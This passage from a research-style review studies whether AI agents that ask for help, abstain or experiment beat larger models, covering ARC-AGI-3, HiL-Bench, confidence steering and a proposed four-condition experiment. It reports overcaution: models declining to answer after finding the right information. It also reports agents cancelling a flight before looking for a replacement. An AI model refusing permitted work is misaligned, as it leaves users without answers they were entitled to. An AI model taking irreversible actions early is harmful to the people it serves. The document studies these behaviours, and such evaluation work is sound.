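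The two set-ups differ in what the agent remembers, not in any advice on how to explore. Zeng, Wang and colleagues changed the strategy in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness, Schema, has the model write the suspected rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what has happened in the game, and plan with the program. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema, compared with OpenAI's 38.3% for the same model with better memory.

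That gap probably overstates the value of the strategy. Some scores came from a second attempt, because Schema reran games that scored below 80 with higher reasoning effort and kept the better result. Harness designers can also study the public games first. In tests by the ARC Prize Foundation, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game but left it at 0% on another.

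### Size and training

Model size seems to affect scores, but it can't fully explain them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.44%, while the lighter Claude Haiku 5.5, released nine days later, scored 2.82%. But Sonnet 5.5 also scored far higher than Opus 5, a model from Anthropic's larger line released two months earlier. Some of that difference may come from the test set-up, since ARC Prize tested Opus 5 before introducing the adapted version.

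Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. Memorizing the public games wouldn't be enough, because the private ones are different, but a developer could generate many new games in the same style. The foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks. In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits work on "pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" but doesn't say whether the training included games.

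One outside test suggests that training on similar games could explain some of the rise. The news site The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, so it was relying on what it already knew. In another puzzle, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on the genre. Greg Kamradt, the president of the ARC Prize Foundation, replied that the results don't rule out broader gains in reasoning. Two puzzles are too few to determine which explanation is right.

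### Exploring when mistakes are cheap

With the adapted set-up and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. It therefore succeeded by learning more from each action, not by exploring more. The foundation had expected AI to keep needing more exploration than people, even after it could solve the games. The run cost about $315 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

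Astra also developed some methods of its own when a harness let it run code. In a maze game, it wrote a separate program for each kind of obstacle, and another to check its predictions against what it observed. This is good evidence that useful habits of information seeking can emerge as models improve in general. It is less clear whether Astra chooses its experiments well, because a strong model might work out the rules from almost any sequence of moves. One could test this by showing one copy of Astra the results of random actions, letting another choose the same number of actions itself, and then comparing how well they play.

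Skill at exploring doesn't guarantee skill at asking people for help. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 99% on ARC-AGI-3 but about 50% on HiL-Bench, while Grok 4.7 scored only 10% on ARC-AGI-3 but 76% on HiL-Bench. HiL-Bench scores also rose steeply in 2026.

Exploration is also unusually safe in these games. A bad move wastes an action or, at worst, loses a life, and some games have an undo key. The rules are deterministic, so an agent doesn't have to repeat an experiment to rule out chance. Every game is winnable, so abstaining is never the right choice. Because the models don't know how the benchmark scores them, their results can't show whether they would experiment more carefully if mistakes had serious consequences.

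On a real booking site, an agent that pressed every unfamiliar button to learn what each one does could cancel a ticket before learning which button to avoid. The agents in *AgentAbstain* that cancelled a flight before looking for a replacement also got their information too late to use it.

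## How the cases compare and what a decisive experiment needs

In most of the nine cases, agents did better when they could get help or information. Few of the experiments show that agents benefited from knowing their own limits, because an agent that asks at random also receives information.

| Case | What an unsure agent could do | What improved | Comparison with scale-up | Main controls missing |
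|---|---|---|---|---|
| AbstentionBench | Decline or ask, without getting a reply | Nothing; it measured how often models declined | Abstention hardly changed from 8B to 405B | Replies that let the model continue |
| Training rewards (TruthRL) | Decline | Half as many errors, slightly fewer right answers | A trained 7B model outscored an untrained 32B model when errors carried a penalty | Forced answers to the declined questions |
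| AgentAbstain | Refuse or ask, without getting a reply | Fewer harmful actions | A lighter Gemini model with strict instructions beat a stronger one without them | Replies that let the agent continue |
| HiL-Bench | Ask a simulated person | Tasks solved | None at equal cost | Random asking, complete tasks |
| Ambig-SWE and SWE-Clar | Ask a simulated user | Tasks solved | Asking added 43 points to a small model; the best model led it by 18 when both asked | Random asking, large models that can't ask |
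| DiscoBench | Search or ask | Ambiguous points passed | No clear gain from longer searches | Random asking, search without asking |
| Small and large models | Pass work to the larger model | Mostly cost | Pairs often came close to the larger model for less money | Unfamiliar tasks, and random handover in some tests |
| YRC-Bench | Let an expert act | Task reward | None | A larger or more broadly trained agent |
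| ARC-AGI-3 | Experiment | Games solved | Better models and better memory explain most of the rise | An equal number of random experiments |

Only YRC-Bench and some of the tests with small and large models included a control that asked at random, and random asking did well in both. In *ReDAct*'s household tasks, for example, calls at random steps produced about 70% of the gain.

### Why the results differ

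The cases differ most in whether the agent lacked knowledge or instructions. *SWE-Clar*'s agents lacked instructions, which only the client could give. In the cascades, the larger model had the same information as the small one, so the small model's questions mainly saved money. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) applies a similar distinction to customer service. An agent should look up order numbers and company policies, and ask the customer about preferences, such as a colour or where to send a refund. A larger model may already know a fact that a smaller one would have to look up, but it can only guess a preference. The advantage of asking over using a larger model therefore depends heavily on how many tasks in a test require knowing preferences that nobody could guess.

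The cost of help also matters, and most of the tests left it out. In *SWE-Clar*, GPT-6 Astra cost about $5.30 more per task than GPT-5.6 Luna. If each reply takes the client one minute and the client's time is worth $60 an hour, answering five questions costs $5, nearly the whole difference.

When help is scarce, an agent also has to save some of it for later. *When Should Agents Check External State?* (Di, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that wait for an event, such as an inspection result that allows them to release an order. Each check uses up part of a fixed allowance. When the allowance was fairly generous, agents could consider only whether a check would improve the current decision and still keep at least 99.9% of the quality of unlimited checking, with 42–54% fewer checks. When the allowance was very small, a policy trained to save checks for later beat the best fixed schedule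 by about two points. To save checks this way, an agent has to recognize its uncertainty and also predict whether it will need the check more later.

Finally, some agents faced familiar tasks and others faced unfamiliar ones. A developer has no past results on unfamiliar tasks for setting a confidence threshold. An agent's confidence may also not reflect the change in task, as with the CoinRun agent when the coin moved.

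### Four conditions and two models

A decisive experiment would run a smaller and a larger model on the same incomplete tasks, with the same computing budget per task. The smaller model could spend what it saves on longer reasoning or further attempts. Each model would work under four conditions:

- It can't ask.
- It asks at random moments.
- It chooses when to ask.
- It has full information from the start.

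Suppose the models solve this many tasks out of 100, before any charge for questions:

| Condition | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Can't ask | 30 | 38 |
| Asks at random | 42 | – |
| Chooses when to ask | 60 | 66 |
| Full information | 75 | – |

The smaller model scores 12 points higher when it asks at random than when it doesn't ask, and this gain comes from the information itself. Choosing when to ask adds another 18 points. That still leaves the model 15 points below its score with full information, because it misses some details, asks for them badly or gets them too late. Even with full information, it fails 25 tasks, and better questions wouldn't help with those.

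The larger model scores 8 points higher than the smaller one when neither can ask questions, and 6 points higher when both choose when to ask. The smaller model with questions beats the larger one without them by 22 points, so in this example scale is a poor substitute for asking.

The two blank cells matter in a real experiment. If the larger model scored 81 with full information, its six-point lead when choosing could come entirely from doing the work better. If it scored 75, like the smaller model, better questions would be the more likely explanation.

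Subtracting a penalty for each question could change the ranking. Suppose the smaller model asks two questions per task, or 200 in all, whether it asks at random or chooses when to ask. Random asking then beats not asking only if the penalty per question is less than 0.06 of a solved task (12/200). Choosing when to ask beats not asking up to a penalty of 0.15, but above 0.11 the larger model without questions does better. Researchers should therefore report results at several penalties, as YRC-Bench does.

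A decisive experiment should optimize the model separately for both alternatives to asking. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) compared agents with unlimited questions, a fixed allowance and no questions, but didn't separately optimize the model for working without questions. A model optimized to ask questions may do worse without them than one optimized to work without them, which would exaggerate the value of asking.

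Extra computation can also be wasted. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents based on 2025 models 21,730 times and found that higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most comparisons. Researchers should therefore tune how each model uses its budget before concluding that scale-up doesn't help.

A decisive experiment also needs enough tasks. If each condition used a separate sample of tasks, reliably detecting the 18-point difference would take roughly 120 tasks per condition, and the six-point difference about 1,000. Running every condition on the same tasks would reduce these numbers. *SWE-Clar* had 100 tasks and HiL-Bench had 300.

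### Making random asking a fair comparison

The random-asking control has to match when the agent asks as well as how often, because early answers tend to help more. It can copy the agent's schedule from a different task. If the agent asked at steps 3 and 9 while repairing a calendar program, then at steps 3 and 9 of repairing a payment program, the harness tells it to ask the most useful question it can think of. This keeps the number and timing of the questions the same, but they no longer depend on what the agent has noticed in the current task.

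An agent could beat this control by recognizing hard tasks, without knowing anything about itself. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found that models were not consistently better at predicting their own correctness than at predicting other models' correctness. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) trained models to predict their own accuracy on different kinds of visual task. This taught each model its general level of accuracy, but it did not reliably teach a model more about which kinds of task it would find hard than training on another model's results did.

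The experiment therefore needs another control, which asks most often on the tasks that other models tend to fail. If this control also solved 60 tasks, the agent's choices about when to ask would reflect how hard the tasks are for models in general, rather than the agent's own limits. Those choices would still be useful, but a separate program could make them.

Knowing that a run will fail is also different from knowing when help would rescue it. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of help directly. They replayed 1,864 recorded runs up to each step except the last, inserted one of four kinds of help, such as a stronger model's next action, and let the agent finish. This produced about 82,000 alternative endings.

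On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, measures of uncertainty identified failing runs with an AUROC of up to 0.73, but they were much worse at showing where to help. Even the best measure's ranking of the steps in a failed run had a median correlation of only 0.15 with how much help at each step improved the result. Helping could also lower the average score, by up to 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the help came at a random step of a successful run.

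Li and colleagues then trained a monitor on the measured benefits. It raised performance by an average of 7.8 points across three benchmarks, 2.9 points more than the strongest of five existing methods triggered by uncertainty. The same replay method would strengthen the proposed experiment because it would show how many tasks an agent could solve with perfectly timed questions. If that number were only 62, an agent that solved 60 could gain little from better timing.

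### Complete tasks and unfamiliar tasks

If every task has something missing, an agent can do well by always asking. The experiment should therefore include complete tasks, in about the proportion that users would send. Suppose a fifth of tasks are incomplete, and choosing when to ask raises the smaller model's score on them from 30 to 60. If needless questions and refusals lower its score on complete tasks from 75 to 70, the overall gain is

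0.2 × 30 − 0.8 × 5 = 2 points.

Kapoor and colleagues describe such losses on a benchmark of web tasks where agents are told not to guess. Some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, declined to answer even after finding the right information, because they weren't sure it was sufficient. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) guards against this by pairing each impossible task with a feasible version and scoring both.

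Making an agent report its uncertainty may also distract it from the task. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), average success over five models and five benchmarks fell each time the reporting became more elaborate, though only from 28.6% with the simplest form to 27.0% with the most elaborate. The condition without questions should leave out such reporting, so that the comparison includes any loss the reporting causes.

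To test transfer, researchers would train the agent and set its thresholds on familiar tasks, then test it unchanged on out-of-distribution ones. These should differ in subject, in the kind of missing detail and in how the simulated user replies. Otherwise an agent that has only learned the format of the test could appear to know its limits. Researchers should judge transfer by whether the 18-point lead over random asking persists, since the total gain from asking could remain large simply because the answers are still useful.

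### Altering the confidence signal

An agent may ask at the right moments for reasons other than its confidence. Researchers can test this by changing the confidence signal while keeping the task and the agent's earlier steps the same. For example, they can shuffle the signal between tasks, so that the agent is just as confident on average but on the wrong tasks. If confidence guides its questions, the number of tasks solved should fall from 60 towards the 42 solved with random asking, and a more accurate signal should raise it above 60. Lowering confidence on every task wouldn't be enough, because the agent would probably just ask more, and more questions help on incomplete tasks anyway.

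Researchers have run parts of this test. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found the direction in which Gemma 3 27B's activations differed between high-confidence and low-confidence questions. They then pushed the activations toward higher or lower confidence as the model answered multiple-choice factual questions.

| Direction of push | Declined | Right | Wrong | Right when it answered |
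|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower confidence | 66.5% | 20% | 14% | 59.2% |
| Higher confidence | 7.0% | 50% | 43% | 53.7% |

The columns for right and wrong answers are calculated from the published rates. The results are strong evidence that something in these activations controls whether the model declines. But pushing towards higher confidence added about as many wrong answers as right ones, so the two scores are nearly equal at *c* = 1. The push mainly changed how often the model declined and had little effect on which questions it declined.

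The direction may also represent a tendency to decline as well as confidence, because Kumaran and colleagues defined high confidence as a large gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in the option to decline. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* reduces this doubt somewhat. In Gemma 4 31B, a direction linked to stated confidence still affected abstention after the researchers removed its overlap with confidence based on token probabilities.

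The same study by Kumaran and colleagues suggests that models' decisions about whether to answer only loosely follow their confidence. Confidence based on GPT-4o's token probabilities separated its right and wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90. When GPT-4o could decline, it answered 43% of the questions and got 69% of those right. By a rough calculation, its accuracy would have been over 90% if it had answered only the 43% with the highest confidence.

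In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) altered confidence by adding a sentence to a model's reasoning. Near the end of the reasoning, they inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer", then let the model continue and either answer or call a tool. Across nine open models and two sets of questions, the doubtful sentence led to more tool calls than the confident one, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. In two larger models, the difference was 53–70 points.

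These changes depended little on whether the model could answer the question alone. A median of 42% of them went in the right direction, towards the tool on questions the model got wrong alone or away from it on questions it got right. That was only two points better than changing the same number of decisions at random. However, the inserted sentence was the same for every question, so a model that always followed it would do no better than random. The models' own confidence may still be useful, because without any inserted sentence they called the tool slightly more often on questions they couldn't answer, by a median of 5.6 points.

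Saxena and Upadhyay recorded decisions to call tools but never ran the tools, so they couldn't measure whether the final answers improved. Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) did run them in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*. They altered Qwen3-4B's activations to make it search more often, which raised its accuracy on questions about obscure subjects from 29% to 56%. But they changed its tendency to search, not its confidence. The model also made about 1.1 searches per question, which left little room to benefit from choosing which questions to search for.

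*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) comes closer to the full test, though its experiment was small. It trained small networks to predict the effects of changes to themselves. Scrambling the link between changes and effects during training raised the average prediction error from 0.014 to 0.074. Correct predictions improved the networks' decisions when the predictions determined the action, but some policies that chose actions directly did at least as well. Predicting the effects of changes to oneself is also a different ability from judging whether one's answer is right.

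A confidence signal can look useful even when it contains no information about the agent. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* replaced agents' confidence at each step with random numbers and multiplied them over the run. On some benchmarks the product still helped to detect failures, presumably because longer runs fail more often and multiplying more numbers gives a smaller product. Shuffling confidence only between runs of similar length would avoid this problem.

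None of these studies shuffled a language-model agent's confidence while it worked and then counted the tasks it solved.

### Training only self-knowledge

The other test would measure whether self-knowledge improves general ability. Researchers would train a model only to predict whether its own attempts succeed, without rewarding it for solving anything. They would then test it on unrelated tasks, with and without the chance to ask questions. An improvement without questions would be the more surprising result. It could happen if the model learned to notice and correct weak steps in its reasoning.

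This test also needs controls, such as a model trained to state its confidence in the right format with no reward for accuracy, and a model trained to predict a different model's successes. Without these controls, researchers can't rule out that an improvement could have come from the extra training or from learning which tasks are hard in general.

The result that looks most favourable comes from Kim, Jang and Yang (2025), in *Verifying Meta-Awareness via Predictive Rewards in Reasoning Models*. They trained models on mathematics and rewarded them for predicting how often they would solve each problem, how long a correct solution would be and which concepts it would use. The table compares a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way with one trained on mathematics alone.

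| Tasks | Mathematics training | With predictions as well |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 56.8% | 60.6% |
| Logic | 70.0% | 71.1% |
| Science | 58.5% | 59.5% |
| Coding | 63.3% | 63.9% |

The gains outside mathematics are about one point or less. They may not come from self-knowledge, because predicting useful concepts is similar to planning a solution. Kim and colleagues found that accuracy rose as the predictions improved during training, but both could have improved because the model was getting better at mathematics.

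In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter agent on household tasks in ALFWorld to state, at every step, its chance of eventually succeeding. For predictions made in the first three steps, training raised the AUROC from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the reward. A format-only control reached 0.71. The agent got better at recognizing which tasks it would fail, but not at recognizing which attempts at the same task would fail.

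The agent's success rate didn't improve. It was 20.1% before training and 18.9–20.3% after, compared with 18.8% for the control. The agent had no way to ask or stop, so it could hardly use what it had learned. In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, success rose from 14.6% to 26.2%, but the training also rewarded winning, which alone could explain the rise.

Self-knowledge seems to be trainable. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), the correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73 with training. Part of this increase may come from a change in measurement, since the researchers measured confidence from the model's words before training and from its internal activations afterwards.

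It can also carry over to new subjects. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a small model only on mathematics, and the model also became better calibrated on the factual questions in SimpleQA, although it could answer very few of them. This transfer isn't dependable. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), training on one kind of self-prediction made two models better at other kinds but made a third model worse at them.

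Training of this sort can also damage other abilities. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) trained models to produce random outputs with stated probabilities, which is a different skill from knowing one's limits. The models got worse at school mathematics, possibly because the training examples were short answers without reasoning. If researchers used similar examples to train self-knowledge, they could see the same decline and wrongly conclude that self-knowledge does harm.

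### Results that would count against the hypothesis

The hypothesis is that knowing the limits of its knowledge lets an agent solve more tasks than it would with the same number of questions asked at random, or with a larger model. The experiment can test this only if full information clearly helps. If it does, several results would count against the hypothesis, using the numbers from the example:

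- The smaller model solves about 42 tasks when it chooses when to ask, no more than with random asking. The benefit then comes from the information alone.
- Asking on tasks that other models fail also solves 60. The agent recognizes difficult tasks but shows no special knowledge of itself.
- The larger model solves 60 or more without asking, at the same total cost. Scale-up can then replace self-knowledge on these tasks.
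- The lead over random asking disappears on unfamiliar tasks, or losses on complete tasks cancel it out.
- Shuffling the confidence signal changes which tasks the agent asks about, but it still solves 60. Its confidence then affects its behaviour without improving its results.

If training only self-knowledge did not improve performance on unrelated tasks, that would count against the broader claim that self-knowledge raises general ability. An agent could still solve more tasks by knowing when to ask, even if it were no better at working alone.
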